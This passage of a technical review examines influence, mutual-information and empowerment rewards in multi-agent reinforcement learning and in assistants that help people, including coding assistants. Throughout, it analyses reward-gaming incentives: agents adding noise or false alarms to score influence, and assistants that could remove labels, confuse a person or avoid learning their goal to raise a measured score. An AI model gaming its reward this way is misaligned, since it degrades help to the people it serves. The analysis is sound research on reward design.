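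The formula alone doesn't show which quantity the program computed. An influencer's network produces action probabilities based on what the influencer sees. Calculating them from the responder's standpoint would require averaging over everything the influencer might be seeing at that moment, but Jaques and colleagues describe averaging only over actions. If the program used the network's probabilities directly, the influencer in the case study earned its reward from the randomness remaining in its policy. Jaques and colleagues call the moments in the case study high influence, which suggests that the influencer's actions were not close to certain in the program's calculation. But "high" is relative to the rest of the run, and they give no values for these moments.

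The third experiment is much less ambiguous because the agent predicts the others from its own view, which therefore belongs to z. Information that only the influencer has can't raise the score there, and an influencer whose action is fully determined by what it sees gets no influence reward. The incentive to randomize should therefore be strongest in this experiment, which also produced the highest total in Cleanup. The descriptions of how influencers moved all come from the first experiment.

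### Whether responders would ignore a noisy influencer

An obvious objection to the coin-flip calculation is that a sensible responder would stop following coin flips, and an influencer that nobody follows earns no reward. Jaques and colleagues make this argument about messages. They argue that a message can influence an agent only if it is useful to that agent, which will otherwise ignore it. They add that this depends on repeated interaction, in which an unreliable sender gradually loses its influence, and may not hold in one-off encounters.

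The argument works against pure noise but is weaker against a mixture of signal and noise, because a responder that wants apples will tolerate some false alarms. In the example above, suppose the influencer always moves when there is an apple and sometimes moves when there isn't. If it moves in a share m of all steps, the chance of finding an apple after a move is 0.05/m. The responder gains by following as long as this chance exceeds the value, in apples, of the time lost on a trip to the patch. If that value is 0.2 apples, the influencer can raise m from 5% to almost 25% before the responder does better by ignoring it.

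The table gives the score at that limit for different trip costs. The last column uses the stricter definition of z, which includes what the influencer sees.

| Cost of a trip, in apples | Steps with a move | Moves with no apple | Score given the responder's view (bits) | Score given both views (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 10% | 0.310 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 50% | 0.469 | 0.283 |
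| 0.2 | 25% | 80% | 0.811 | 0.705 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 90% | 1.000 | 0.948 |

The responder can ignore the influencer, so the influencer sends few false alarms when trips carry a high penalty. If the penalty is low, the influencer can send mostly false alarms and nearly triple its score. At a penalty of 0.2, four fifths of its moves are false alarms, and only 0.106 of the 0.811 bits it earns are about apples. The rest is noise, which the responder tolerates because it finds apples often enough to make up for the wasted trips.

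False alarms also take up the influencer's time. If it too loses 0.2 apples on each needless trip, the first false alarms increase its total reward once β exceeds 0.2/4.25, or about 0.047 apples per bit. Neither agent would calculate this. A learning influencer might exceed the limit until the responder stopped reacting, then send fewer false alarms only because needless trips no longer earned it anything. The responder's reply therefore limits the noise, and the limit depends on how much the responder loses by reacting.

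The message experiment provides the best evidence that real responders were getting something useful. Jaques and colleagues sampled 100 combinations of settings and seeds and found that the agents most influenced by messages also tended to collect more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. In the false-alarm example, a responder gains nothing from following when the influencer's noise reaches the limit, so a strong positive correlation is evidence against influencers pushing their noise that far. The correlation doesn't establish that the messages caused the higher reward, because agents that have learned the game well may be better both at collecting apples and at using messages, and some settings may improve both.

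A second measurement, speaker consistency, tests more directly whether the messages are noise. It measures how closely an agent's symbols correspond to its own actions, for example whether it always sends the same symbol when it cleans the river. Symbols chosen at random would score near zero. Agents with the influence reward scored higher than the ablated agents, even though in the best Cleanup setting their symbols were rewarded only for influence, not for apples. The influence reward on its own therefore did not reduce the messages to noise, which is the strongest result in the paper against the prediction. The agents could not have earned more influence reward by moving erratically here, because the reward applied only to their symbols.

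Influence was also rare, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of steps, and messages and responses showed much mutual information only in those steps. This pattern fits a sender that reports rare events, as in the apple example, where one step in twenty carries 4.32 bits and the others carry almost none. It fits equally well with a sender that produces a rare symbol for no reason and a responder that happens to react.

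In the first experiment, Jaques and colleagues also tried giving the influence reward to the responder. This sometimes helped, and they used it in their best Cleanup setting. A responder with this bonus is rewarded for reacting to the influencer's actions, even when those actions carry no information. It loses reward by ignoring noise, so it would tolerate more false alarms than the table allows. The quiet influencer comes from the same experiment and game, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that an independent responder keeps an influencer's actions informative. The responder did not receive the influence reward in the best Harvest setting or in the experiments with messages and learned models.

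### Entropy bonuses and replications

Jaques and colleagues tuned the size of the agents' entropy bonus separately for each design. If the influence reward already supplied randomness, the best separate bonus might be smaller. These are the tuned values, multiplied by 1,000:

| Experiment and game | Standard agents | Ablated version | Influence agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible actions, Cleanup | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.248 |
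| Visible actions, Harvest | 0.687 | 1.84 | 0.25 |
| Messages, Cleanup | 1.76 | 0.249 | 3.05 |
| Messages, Harvest | 0.687 | 0.174 | 2.20 |
| Learned models, Cleanup | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Learned models, Harvest | 0.687 | 4.95 | 2.23 |

I would not treat the table as evidence for or against the prediction. In the first experiment, the influence agents' entropy bonus is about seven times smaller than the ablated agents' in both games, which fits the prediction. In the message experiment, it is about twelve times larger. That bonus applies to moves, which earned no influence reward, so there was no randomness from influence for it to replace. Since a twelvefold difference can arise for other reasons, the sevenfold difference is hard to interpret. With learned models, where the incentive to randomize should be strongest, the Cleanup value didn't change. Each number is also the single best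 result of a random search for high group reward, and nothing indicates how much worse a different bonus would have done.

Few independent studies have tested the reward. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the version with learned models and rewarded all five agents for influencing any agent they could see. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead of the original algorithm. In Cleanup, the influence agents did only marginally better than agents with no intrinsic reward, and about as well as agents given a curiosity reward for reaching situations they failed to predict. In Harvest, most of the methods performed alike.

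The influence reward matched curiosity, so the original gains may not have come from influence specifically. Jaques and colleagues' ablated agents had no extra reward, so that comparison can't separate the effect of influence from the effect of any incentive to try new things. But Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps, which may be too few for the benefits of influence to appear or for erratic behaviour to develop. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), which compares published Cleanup scores without rerunning the influence agents, puts the original result at about 200 points after 300 million steps.

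*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, combined curiosity with empowerment in Cleanup and Harvest. It reports no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the outcome under PPO, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest. Both findings come from untuned runs, so they are weak evidence of how a well-tuned influence reward would perform.

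No published run of Cleanup or Harvest appears to show agents becoming erratic because of an influence reward. This is limited evidence that it doesn't happen, because no one has measured erratic behaviour directly. Xiang and colleagues counted the apples each agent ate and the waste it cleaned, but these counts cannot distinguish an agent that moves at random from one that is merely unskilled. Jaques and colleagues measured group reward, equality and coordination. Neither group reports the entropy of the influencer's actions given what the influencer could see, which is the one quantity that would distinguish an agent that signals sparingly from one that adds noise.

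## Three systems in which action entropy can be tracked separately

Three later systems make the randomness of agents' actions easier to examine because each computes its reward from quantities that include the entropy of an agent's own actions. The systems differ in which agent earns the reward. An agent rewarded for reacting to another agent loses reward by acting at random, the opposite of the result in the copying game.

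### Simultaneous actions and a shared random input

Jaques and colleagues' reward compares one agent's action with another agent's later reaction. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for coordinating simultaneous actions. In its example of wolves closing in on prey, a wolf that waits a step to react arrives late. The algorithm, VM3-AC, adds the mutual information between agents' simultaneous actions to the task reward.

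If two agents see the same situation and choose at the same time from separate policies, the mutual information between their actions is zero, however random each one is. Kim and colleagues' method, VM3-AC, therefore feeds the same random vector z, redrawn at every step, into every agent's policy. The vector works like the red light in the earlier driving example. VM3-AC rewards coordination, so a high score doesn't mean that one agent influenced another.

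Calculating the mutual information directly would require the true probability of one agent's action given the other's. Kim and colleagues train a network q to predict it instead. If the true distribution is p, the average log-probability that q gives to agent B's action is

E[log q(b|a,s)] = −H(B|A,s) − E[D(p‖q)].

The divergence D is never negative, so the left side is at most −H(B|A,s). Putting this into I(A;B|s) = H(B|s) − H(B|A,s) gives a lower bound:

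I(A;B|s) ≥ H(B|s) + E[log q(b|a,s)].

The bound is exact when the predictions are. The same argument works with A and B swapped, and the average of the two versions is

I(A;B|s) ≥ ½[H(A|s) + H(B|s)] + ½E[log q(b|a,s) + log q(a|b,s)].

The first bracket is an entropy bonus on each agent's own actions. The second rewards agents for making their actions predictable from one another. Among N agents, agent i earns this bonus on top of the task reward:

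βH(Aᵢ|s) + (β/N) Σ E[log q(aᵢ|aⱼ,s) + log q(aⱼ|aᵢ,s)],

where the sum runs over the other agents j and β is the weight that the designer chooses.

This formula weights entropy slightly too heavily. Adding up the bound over all pairs of agents gives each agent's entropy a weight of N − 1 for every 1 on a prediction term, but Kim and colleagues use N. With accurate predictions, agent i's bonus works out as

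(β/N) [2 Σ I(Aᵢ;Aⱼ|s) + H(Aᵢ|s) − Σ H(Aⱼ|s)].

Agent i cannot change the last sum while the other policies stay fixed. It therefore earns β/N for each bit of its own entropy, even if its actions are independent of the other agents' actions.

A second departure is that the program calculates each agent's entropy given z, which leaves out the randomness that the agents share. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this approximation and say it works well. The table shows its effect on two agents that each go left or right, with β = 1 and accurate predictions.

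| Behaviour | H(A\|s) | I(A;B\|s) | Bonus to A, full formula | Bonus to A, with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always go left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both follow one shared coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each flips its own coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A flips a coin, B always goes left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The full formula gives the highest reward for following the shared coin. The shortcut gives no reward for that, but an agent whose partner always goes left can still increase its reward by flipping its own coin.

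### Scores, and entropy as exploration

Kim and colleagues tested VM3-AC on four tasks with continuous movement: multi-walker, predator-prey, cooperative treasure collection and cooperative navigation. They compared it with the standard multi-agent algorithm MADDPG, the exploration method MAVEN, a version of VM3-AC without the bonus or z, and the learned-model version of Jaques and colleagues' social influence reward. Averaged over seven seeds, VM3-AC's learning curves ended highest, with large leads in multi-walker and in predator-prey with four agents. The social influence reward beat the version of VM3-AC without the bonus. VM3-AC also outperformed five other algorithms on three StarCraft II battles with sparse rewards.

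Kim and colleagues treat the entropy term as exploration. When a reward requires two agents to coordinate, agents that explore separately may rarely find that reward. For example, if two agents must choose the same one of ten directions, independent random choices match one time in ten, while choices driven by a shared random number can match every time. In predator-prey with four agents, catching a prey takes two of them. Early in training, VM3-AC agents spread out in pairs, while agents with an ordinary entropy bonus tended to wander separately. The VM3-AC agents also earned more reward than the agents with the ordinary bonus.

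Removing z lowered VM3-AC's performance, but it still outperformed the agents with the ordinary bonus. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to the prediction network. The prediction terms also cancel most of the bonus for independent randomness, so part of the advantage may come from a weaker entropy bonus. And because the shortcut doesn't reward shared randomness, the pairing may come more from giving every agent the same z than from any reward for coordination.

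Random exploration is useful if mistakes during training are cheap and the designer can switch the randomness off afterwards. Both conditions hold here. For the test below, each agent took the average action of its policy instead of a random sample. Kim and colleagues then compared a fresh z at each step with a constant z fixed at its mean:

| Predator-prey | Random z | Constant z |
|---|---|---|
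| 2 agents | 413 | 409 |
| 3 agents | 734 | 743 |
| 4 agents | 1123 | 1147 |

With a constant z and no sampling, the situation fully determines an agent's action. The entropy and the mutual information are then both zero, yet the scores barely change, so the agents keep whatever they gained from randomness after it is removed. An agent that keeps learning after deployment, or trains among people, could not remove its randomness this way.

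An appendix to *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a simpler case. Two agents start on opposite sides of a plane and learn to use z to move towards each other. They still meet when z is constant. However, they learned this from the task reward alone, so the example is evidence for the value of the shared input but provides little evidence about the mutual-information bonus.

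The size of the bonus also mattered. In multi-walker, Kim and colleagues tried β at 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, and values between 0.05 and 0.1 worked well. The comparisons include reward but not the size of the entropy term, so they don't show how random the agents became during training.

### A robot rewarded for responding to a person

Transfer entropy measures how much one agent's past helps to predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past already reveals. For a flow from Y to X,

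TE(Y→X) = H(Xₜ | past of X) − H(Xₜ | past of X, past of Y).

Transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information with a direction in time. In traffic, transfer entropy from the front car to the follower would be high if the front car's earlier swerves helped predict the follower's next braking. A common cause such as a traffic light can still raise it, as with other forms of mutual information.

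Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, add or subtract transfer entropy in a robot's reward, which they describe as promoting or resisting influence. The information flows from the person's past to the robot's next action, so the person is the influencer and the robot, which earns the reward, is the responder.

A responder can't raise this score by adding its own noise. Suppose an influencer goes left and right equally often. A responder that always copies it, or always does the opposite, shares 1 bit with it. A responder that flips a coin each turn to choose between copying and opposing shares 0 bits. In general, if the influencer's policy is fixed, mixing two response rules never scores above the average of their separate scores. The reverse holds for an influencer in the copying game.

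The main experiment uses a corridor 11 cells long and 5 wide. Two players start at opposite ends, and on each turn they move forward while going left, straight or right. Each has a private goal, either to meet the other or to pass. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of simulated agents for 30,000 episodes, with six random seeds. When the two goals matched, the pairs succeeded this often:

| Pair | Success with matching goals |
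|---|---|
| Neither agent has the reward | 63.5% |
| One promotes influence | 77.0% |
| Both promote influence | 91.7% |
| Both resist influence | 49.7% |

Responding readily also made an agent easier to exploit. When the goals conflicted, the agent that promoted influence won only 36.6% of rounds against an ordinary agent.

The evidence from people is weaker. In a virtual corridor, 26 people played 100 rounds against each of three agents. In an early analysis of the last 20 rounds, they did significantly better with the agent that promoted influence, whether or not the goals matched. In a physical corridor, 21 people walked towards a Fetch robot, 80 times for each of two policies. In an earlier sample of 10, the policies had differed significantly. With 21, people cooperated somewhat better with the robot that promoted influence, but the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.057),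 and they showed no clear difference when the goals conflicted (p = 0.51). I would treat the virtual result with some caution too, since the larger physical trial weakened the original finding.

### Why the entropy stayed at 1.585 bits

Jiang and colleagues also measured the two terms of transfer entropy separately in trained agents. Both are entropies of the rewarded agent's own action, one calculated without information about the partner and the other with it. The entropy without the partner's information stayed at its maximum in every condition. This maximum is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, the entropy of a choice among three equally likely moves. The transfer entropies below come from pairs of the same type, and subtracting them from 1.585 gives the middle column.

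| Reward | Entropy without partner's information | Entropy with it | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes influence | 1.585 | 0.15 | 1.44 |
| None | 1.585 | 1.03 | 0.56 |
| Resists influence | 1.585 | 1.12 | 0.47 |

Agents rewarded for influence therefore became much more predictable to anyone who could see what their partners were doing. Without that information, their moves would look like random choices among three actions, so an entropy measurement that ignores the partner would make a highly responsive agent seem completely erratic.

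This is good evidence that rewarding an agent for being influenced does not make it act at random. It does not directly test the prediction from the copying game, which concerns the agent doing the influencing. The measurement also could not have detected an increase in overall variety, because the entropy without the partner's information was already at its maximum.

That ceiling may come partly from the calculation. The agents learn a numerical value for each move in each combination of their own and their partner's recent paths. To get a policy that doesn't depend on the partner, Jiang and colleagues average these values over every possible partner path and convert the averages into probabilities. A true average policy would instead average the probabilities, weighted by how often each path occurs. If paths that never occurred in training count as zeros, they bring the averaged values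 closer together and raise the entropy, whatever the agent has learned. Jiang and colleagues' simpler explanation is that no move in this game is better than another unless an agent can see its partner.

In a control experiment, Jiang and colleagues rewarded agents only for lowering their action entropy conditioned on the partner's information. If the entropy without that information had stayed at 1.585 bits throughout training, this reward would have differed from the transfer-entropy reward only by scaling and a constant. But pairs trained on the control reward succeeded in 67.1% of rounds with matching goals, compared with 91.7% for the transfer-entropy reward. Either the scaling mattered, or the entropy without the partner's information changed during training. In the second case, the transfer-entropy reward may have encouraged more varied actions early on, which measurements of trained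 agents would miss.

Jiang and colleagues later tried the reward in a simulated car, with a better method of averaging over the surrounding vehicles' possible actions. Cars rewarded for influence drove faster, followed more closely and crashed more often. Transfer entropy was higher when vehicles were close, so a car could earn more reward by going where others constrained its choices. This resembles the reckless driver from the beginning of the report, but the results don't include action entropies, and aggressive driving isn't necessarily random.

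### Rewarding growth in mutual information

*Wanting to be Understood* studies two agents that are rewarded both for influencing each other and for being influenced. They move around a circle by going left, going right or staying still. Each agent senses only a signal when it crosses something, which may be the other agent, a fixed object or the other agent's "shadow", a point that follows that agent at a set distance. When an agent crosses the other's shadow, only the agent doing the crossing gets a signal.

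The agents learn from sequences of four steps. If an agent moves and causes a change in the crossing signal, then stays still for two steps and feels further changes, the sequence counts towards its influence reward. If it first stays still and feels changes, then moves and causes its own, the sequence counts towards its "impressionability" reward, for being influenced. The agent keeps its last 20 sequences and counts how often each pattern of sensations occurs with each pattern of movement. It uses these counts to estimate mutual information. Its reward is the estimate from all 20 sequences minus the estimate from the oldest 15, so a strong relationship earns no extra reward just by continuing.

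Small samples can make a relationship look stronger than it is. With only two sequences, one in which left follows left and one in which right follows right, the estimated mutual information would be 1 bit. To prevent this, the agents add pseudo-counts, which are imaginary observations placed in every cell of the table before the real ones. Adding one to each of the four cells lowers the estimate to 0.08 bits.

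Subtracting the older estimate removes most of the reward for a steady stream of noise. Over a long run of steady behaviour, the average reward is the average estimate from 20 sequences minus the average estimate from 15. If an influencer flips a coin on every turn and the responder always copies it, the true mutual information is 1 bit, and exact estimates would cancel. Pseudo-counts leave a small difference because they affect the smaller sample more. With one pseudo-count per cell, the estimates average about 0.563 and 0.488 bits, so steady noise still earns roughly 0.075 bits each time, and a steady stream of useful signals would earn no more.

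Agents can also collect this reward in other ways. An episode lasts 100 steps, or 25 sequences if they don't overlap, so if the buffer starts empty, the agents spend most of the episode filling it. During that time, even noise can make the estimate grow. A deterministic influencer that alternates between ten sequences of left and ten of right, with a responder that always copies it, also earns about 0.06 bits on average with exact estimates. A 20-sequence buffer always contains ten of each direction, while 15 sequences can never split evenly and usually split ten to five.

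The reward for being influenced discourages random action more strongly. An agent that ignores what it has just felt can still earn the influence reward if its partner responds, but it earns nothing for being influenced.

In five runs, agents with both rewards crossed each other far more often than they crossed shadows or fixed objects. Agents with only a curiosity reward showed no such preference. In a typical run with both rewards, crossings between the agents had fallen by about iteration 1500 while their rewards were still rising, which suggests that they were learning more systematic interactions, not just meeting more often. Their movements were less stereotyped than those of agents rewarded for imitation, which fits an incentive for variety. The published results don't include the entropy of the movements, although it could have been calculated from the agents' tables of counts.

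Removing the reward for being influenced did not reduce the number of crossings, because the agents took turns influencing each other. That reward mattered more in another task, where one agent earned points based on which half of the circle its partner was in. The partner earned nothing for being there and didn't know which half was right. With both rewards, the informed agent learned to guide its partner to the correct half. With only the influence reward, it was less successful, and with neither, the partner didn't cooperate.

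### Pairing influence with a penalty for surprise

Sun, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Cooperative Multi-Agent Exploration via Surprise Minimization and Social Influence Maximization*, combine a mutual-information bonus with a penalty that discourages erratic behaviour more directly. Their method estimates how common each state is under an agent's current policy and rewards the agent less in unfamiliar states. They argue that this penalty alone would make agents too passive, while the influence bonus keeps them interacting. In nine simulated movement tasks, the combined method outperformed three existing algorithms, including the one it builds on. They did not test the penalty and the bonus separately, so the gain can't be attributed to either. The penalty applies to the entropy of states, not of actions, so in the copying game, where no action affects the next turn, an influencer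 could choose its actions by coin flip forever without being penalised.

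## Empowerment computed from actual behaviour

The rewards described so far depend on what an agent actually does. Empowerment, the most information an agent could pass to later states, does not, so an agent can maximize it while behaving steadily. In the two-turn copying game, the responder stays for the second turn only if the influencer first goes left. An influencer rewarded for mutual information goes left on the first turn about 64% of the time, because occasionally going right brings an immediate reward. An influencer that maximizes empowerment goes left every time, because the capacity is 0.531 bits in the state where the responder stays and zero in the state where there is nobody to influence.

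Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a 2016 method by Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton for computer-controlled companions in games. It combines the companion's and the player's own empowerment with a transfer capacity between them. In a driving example, a driver many miles ahead of the follower has no transfer empowerment, while a driver directly in front has 0.322 bits. A driver who maximized it would pull in front of another car, which the follower might dislike, but could then hold a steady course because the measure gives no reason to swerve.

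To calculate a capacity, a designer needs the response rule for every action, including actions the agent never takes. The designer can write this rule down for a small game, but in a large one the agent usually has to learn what its actions do from its own experience. Designers often then replace the maximum with the mutual information between actions and outcomes under the agent's current policy, which brings back the incentive to randomize.

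### A learned reward that contains an entropy bonus

Belikov derives a reward for this on-policy empowerment. An agent that takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′ earns

r = log q(a|s,s′) − log π(a|s).

π is the agent's policy, and q is an inverse model, a network that learns to guess which action led from s to s′. The second part of the reward averages to H(A|s), the entropy of the agent's actions. As in VM3-AC, imperfect guesses can only lower the average reward, so the expected reward is a lower bound for on-policy empowerment. Belikov prefers guessing actions to predicting states because it is usually easier. In a simple grid, a step from the central cell could end in any of four neighbouring cells, but only one move explains each outcome.

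In that grid, a trained inverse model always identifies the action correctly, so log q is zero and the agent earns −log π(a|s). In the central cell, it earns 2 bits per step if it picks uniformly among the four moves, and nothing if it always goes up. The reward is in effect an entropy bonus for actions with visible effects. If the moves had none, the inverse model could not tell them apart, and its errors would cancel the entropy.

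Belikov points out that this training can also draw the agent toward states where the capacity is high, as empowerment proper would. But the agent gets no reward in such a state until it varies its actions there. Belikov expects some agents to get stuck playing with any object that has many controllable settings, such as an elaborate switch.

Continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, make the problem worse. Suppose the next state equals the action plus some noise, and both follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ for the actions and N for the noise. The mutual information is then

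I = ½ log₂(1 + σ²/N²).

With N = 1, the score is 0.5 bits at σ = 1, 3.33 bits at σ = 10 and 6.64 bits at σ = 100. Once σ is well above N, every doubling of σ adds about 1 bit, without limit. Belikov describes this as an incentive to increase the magnitude of actions, but magnitude alone doesn't raise the score. A driver who holds the wheel hard over at a constant angle has σ = 0 and scores zero. To score higher, the driver has to throw the wheel from side to side.

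The score also becomes infinite as the noise disappears, because the action can then be recovered from the next state with unlimited precision. Belikov suggests limiting the range or variance of the actions and adding noise to the actions or observations. This keeps the score finite, but the best policy within the limits is still random.

### Cards, a notebook and an exchange of messages

Some actions have no visible effect until another action follows. In one of Belikov's examples, an agent makes two binary choices and then learns only whether they differed. If the first choice is a coin flip, knowing only the second doesn't help predict the result, although the two together determine it. Belikov therefore also considers rewards for whole sequences of actions, where the inverse model uses the first and last states to predict all the actions between them.

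The reward again subtracts the log-probability of the agent's action sequence, and Belikov compares two ways to calculate that log-probability. The marginal version uses the overall probability of the sequence, averaged over everything the agent might have seen along the way. The causal version uses the probability the policy gave each action, given what the agent had actually seen.

Belikov's card game shows why the choice between the marginal and causal versions matters. On each turn a dealer puts a random card on the table, and a robot waves left if it is red and right if it is black. Anyone who sees the cards afterwards can work out every wave, so the marginal version gives the robot 10 bits for ten cards, even though its waving changed nothing. The causal version removes this reward for copying the surroundings, because each wave is certain once the robot has seen the card.

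The next table extends the example to other behaviour over ten turns, where red and black cards are equally common on average and the inverse model guesses accurately.

| What the robot does | What remains at the end | Marginal version (bits) | Causal version (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves according to the cards | The cards | 10 | 0 |
| Waves according to the cards | Nothing | 0 | −10 |
| Writes down each card's colour | The notebook | 10 | 0 |
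| Writes one of two symbols at random | The notebook | 10 | 10 |
| Writes the same symbol every time | The notebook | 0 | 0 |

Under the causal version, a robot that keeps an accurate record gets no reward, while one that writes symbols at random gets the maximum, which is log₂ K bits per turn when there are K symbols to choose from. Belikov concludes that a policy might learn to write at random. For the same reason, truthful reports about the apples in Cleanup got no reward once the score accounted for everything the influencer saw.

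Two agents can also use each other as notebooks. In Belikov's message exchange, both can get the maximum reward if they take turns sending random messages and giving predictable replies. They have to alternate because a reply fully determined by the previous message has no entropy, so its sender gets no reward for it.

It is also unclear why either agent would keep replying, because this reward increases when an agent receives predictable replies but not when it gives them. The agents in *Wanting to be Understood* had a separate reward for being influenced, which could give them a reason to reply. Belikov does not report training agents on the card game either.

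As a remedy, Belikov proposes making energy scarce. Every action would use energy, and a tired agent's movements would become weaker and noisier, so it would have to stop playing and find food. An agent might also refuse to spend energy on replies. But if erratic and steady actions use the same amount of energy, scarcity limits how long the agent can act erratically but gives it no reason to act steadily.

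### Rewarding an assistant for a person's influence

Some designers reward an assistant for a person's influence instead of its own. The assistant then can't raise the score simply by randomizing its own actions, but it can steer the person into situations where they act unpredictably.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure how much a person's current action reveals about a later state. The later state lies a random number of steps ahead, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead it tends to be. The assistant maximizes

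E[Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)],

where aₜ is the person's action, s⁺ is the later state and the sum runs over time. The formula has no maximum over possible actions. It uses the person's actual policy, and later papers call the quantity effective empowerment to distinguish it from the original measure.

Confusion can count as influence. For example, an assistant might decide whether to label four buttons that each open a different door. If it labels them, a person presses the button for the door they want. Otherwise, they press one at random.

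| Door the person wants | Buttons | Measured influence (bits) | Reaches the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same one | Labelled | 0 | 100% |
| Always the same one | Unlabelled | 2 | 25% |
| Each equally often | Labelled | 2 | 100% |
| Each equally often | Unlabelled | 2 | 25% |

An assistant that maximized this score would remove the labels for a person who always wants the same door, and would have no preference if the person's wishes varied. The person's capacity is 2 bits in every row, so an assistant that maximized empowerment itself would have no preference in either case.

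The result also depends on what the assistant knows. If it could see which door the person wanted, the value in the third row would fall to zero, because the person's choice would no longer be uncertain. Myers and colleagues similarly warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might exploit the reward. In this example, it could make the person seem more influential by not finding out what they want.

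Myers and colleagues do prove a connection between their measure and a person's success. For a long enough horizon,

√(influence) ≤ (β/e) × (average reward),

where β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions. High influence then guarantees a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person could have any of a wide range of goals, spread evenly over the possible states, that the person tends to choose actions that serve the goal, and that every state is reachable. A person who always wants the same door violates the first assumption, and one who presses unlabelled buttons at random violates the second.

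Myers and colleagues estimate influence by training networks to recognize which later states followed which earlier ones. One score uses the person's action and another leaves it out. Subtracting the second from the first gives the log-ratio of the later state's probability with and without knowledge of the action. The subtraction matters because a future can be easy to predict from the current state alone. Belikov shows that a reward without this subtraction can favour a few predictable states, regardless of what the agent's actions contribute.

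The method worked well in simulation. In a grid where the assistant moved blocks out of a person's way, it matched an earlier method, AvE, on the easiest task and did better on harder ones. AvE judges a person's options by how widely random actions would spread the final states, so it does not depend on how the person really acts. Myers and colleagues also tested three kitchens in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where a program trained to imitate a player took the person's role:

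| Kitchen | Influence reward | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one episode, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. Following the person's lead made their choice of pot matter more. The scores suggest that the assistants were helpful rather than confusing, but the tasks gave them no obvious way to hide information from the person. Myers and colleagues did not test the assistants with real people.

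### A coding assistant that stops when the next text is uncertain

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to assistants that suggest code. Such an assistant often guesses too far ahead, and the programmer then has to fix the mistakes. Ellis and colleagues want it to write the routine parts and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

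They start from the information that the person's next piece of text carries about future text. Like any mutual information, this cannot exceed the entropy of the choice itself:

influence ≤ H(next text | text so far).

Ellis and colleagues then use the entropy, which is an upper bound on the influence, in place of the influence itself. As in Belikov's notebook, anything a person types in a document stays there unless someone deletes it. If the future text includes the next piece the person types, the entropy equals the influence, so random typing would count as a great deal of influence. The connection to reward that Myers and colleagues proved doesn't apply here, because it needs a discount factor close to one and Ellis and colleagues set theirs to zero.

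Their training method takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and asks a pre-trained language model how likely the following text is. It keeps the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂(probability of the continuation) < η

and trains the assistant to produce it. The threshold η controls how much the assistant may guess. At η = 0.32, the model must give the whole continuation a probability above 80%. At η = 4, it need only exceed one in sixteen.

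Suppose a programmer is about to choose one of eight equally likely names for a variable, and then whether to sort a list in ascending or descending order. The name has an entropy of 3 bits and the sorting order has 1, even though only the sorting order changes what the program does. With η = 4, the training text would include the name and stop before the sorting order, because the two choices together reach 4 bits. If the programmer chose the sorting order first, the text would include that and stop before the name. The cutoff depends on how uncertain the choices are, whether or not they are important.

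A person who typed letters at random would score log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, per keystroke. Under this method, however, the assistant would not increase its reward by making anyone type that way. The programs already exist and the model that scores them is fixed, so the assistant's suggestions cannot change its training signal. A well-trained assistant would make no suggestion when the typing is random. By contrast, an assistant rewarded during live use for making a person's next text less predictable would have an incentive to confuse them.

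It also helps that the model is given the program so far but not the problem the programmer is solving. Choices that depend on the problem therefore remain uncertain, and the assistant leaves them to the programmer. If the model were also given the problem, it might predict those choices with confidence.

Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming-contest problems and tested them on 554 others. A larger language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, played the programmer, who could accept or reject each suggestion and then add some code. The assistants outperformed others trained on continuations of fixed or random length. This is good evidence that the choice of stopping point matters. With one assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems as with the best alternative. Gemma had also written the training solutions,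 which might have favoured the method, but the programmer still solved more problems with these assistants when a different model played that role.

In a double-blind study, 18 people tried an assistant trained with η = 4 and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens, or short pieces of text, per suggestion:

| Measure | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for practical use | 78% | 22% |
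| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. But the trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, and the study had no comparison that matched it in both number and length. People may have preferred it because it interrupted them less, regardless of where its suggestions stopped.

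### Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

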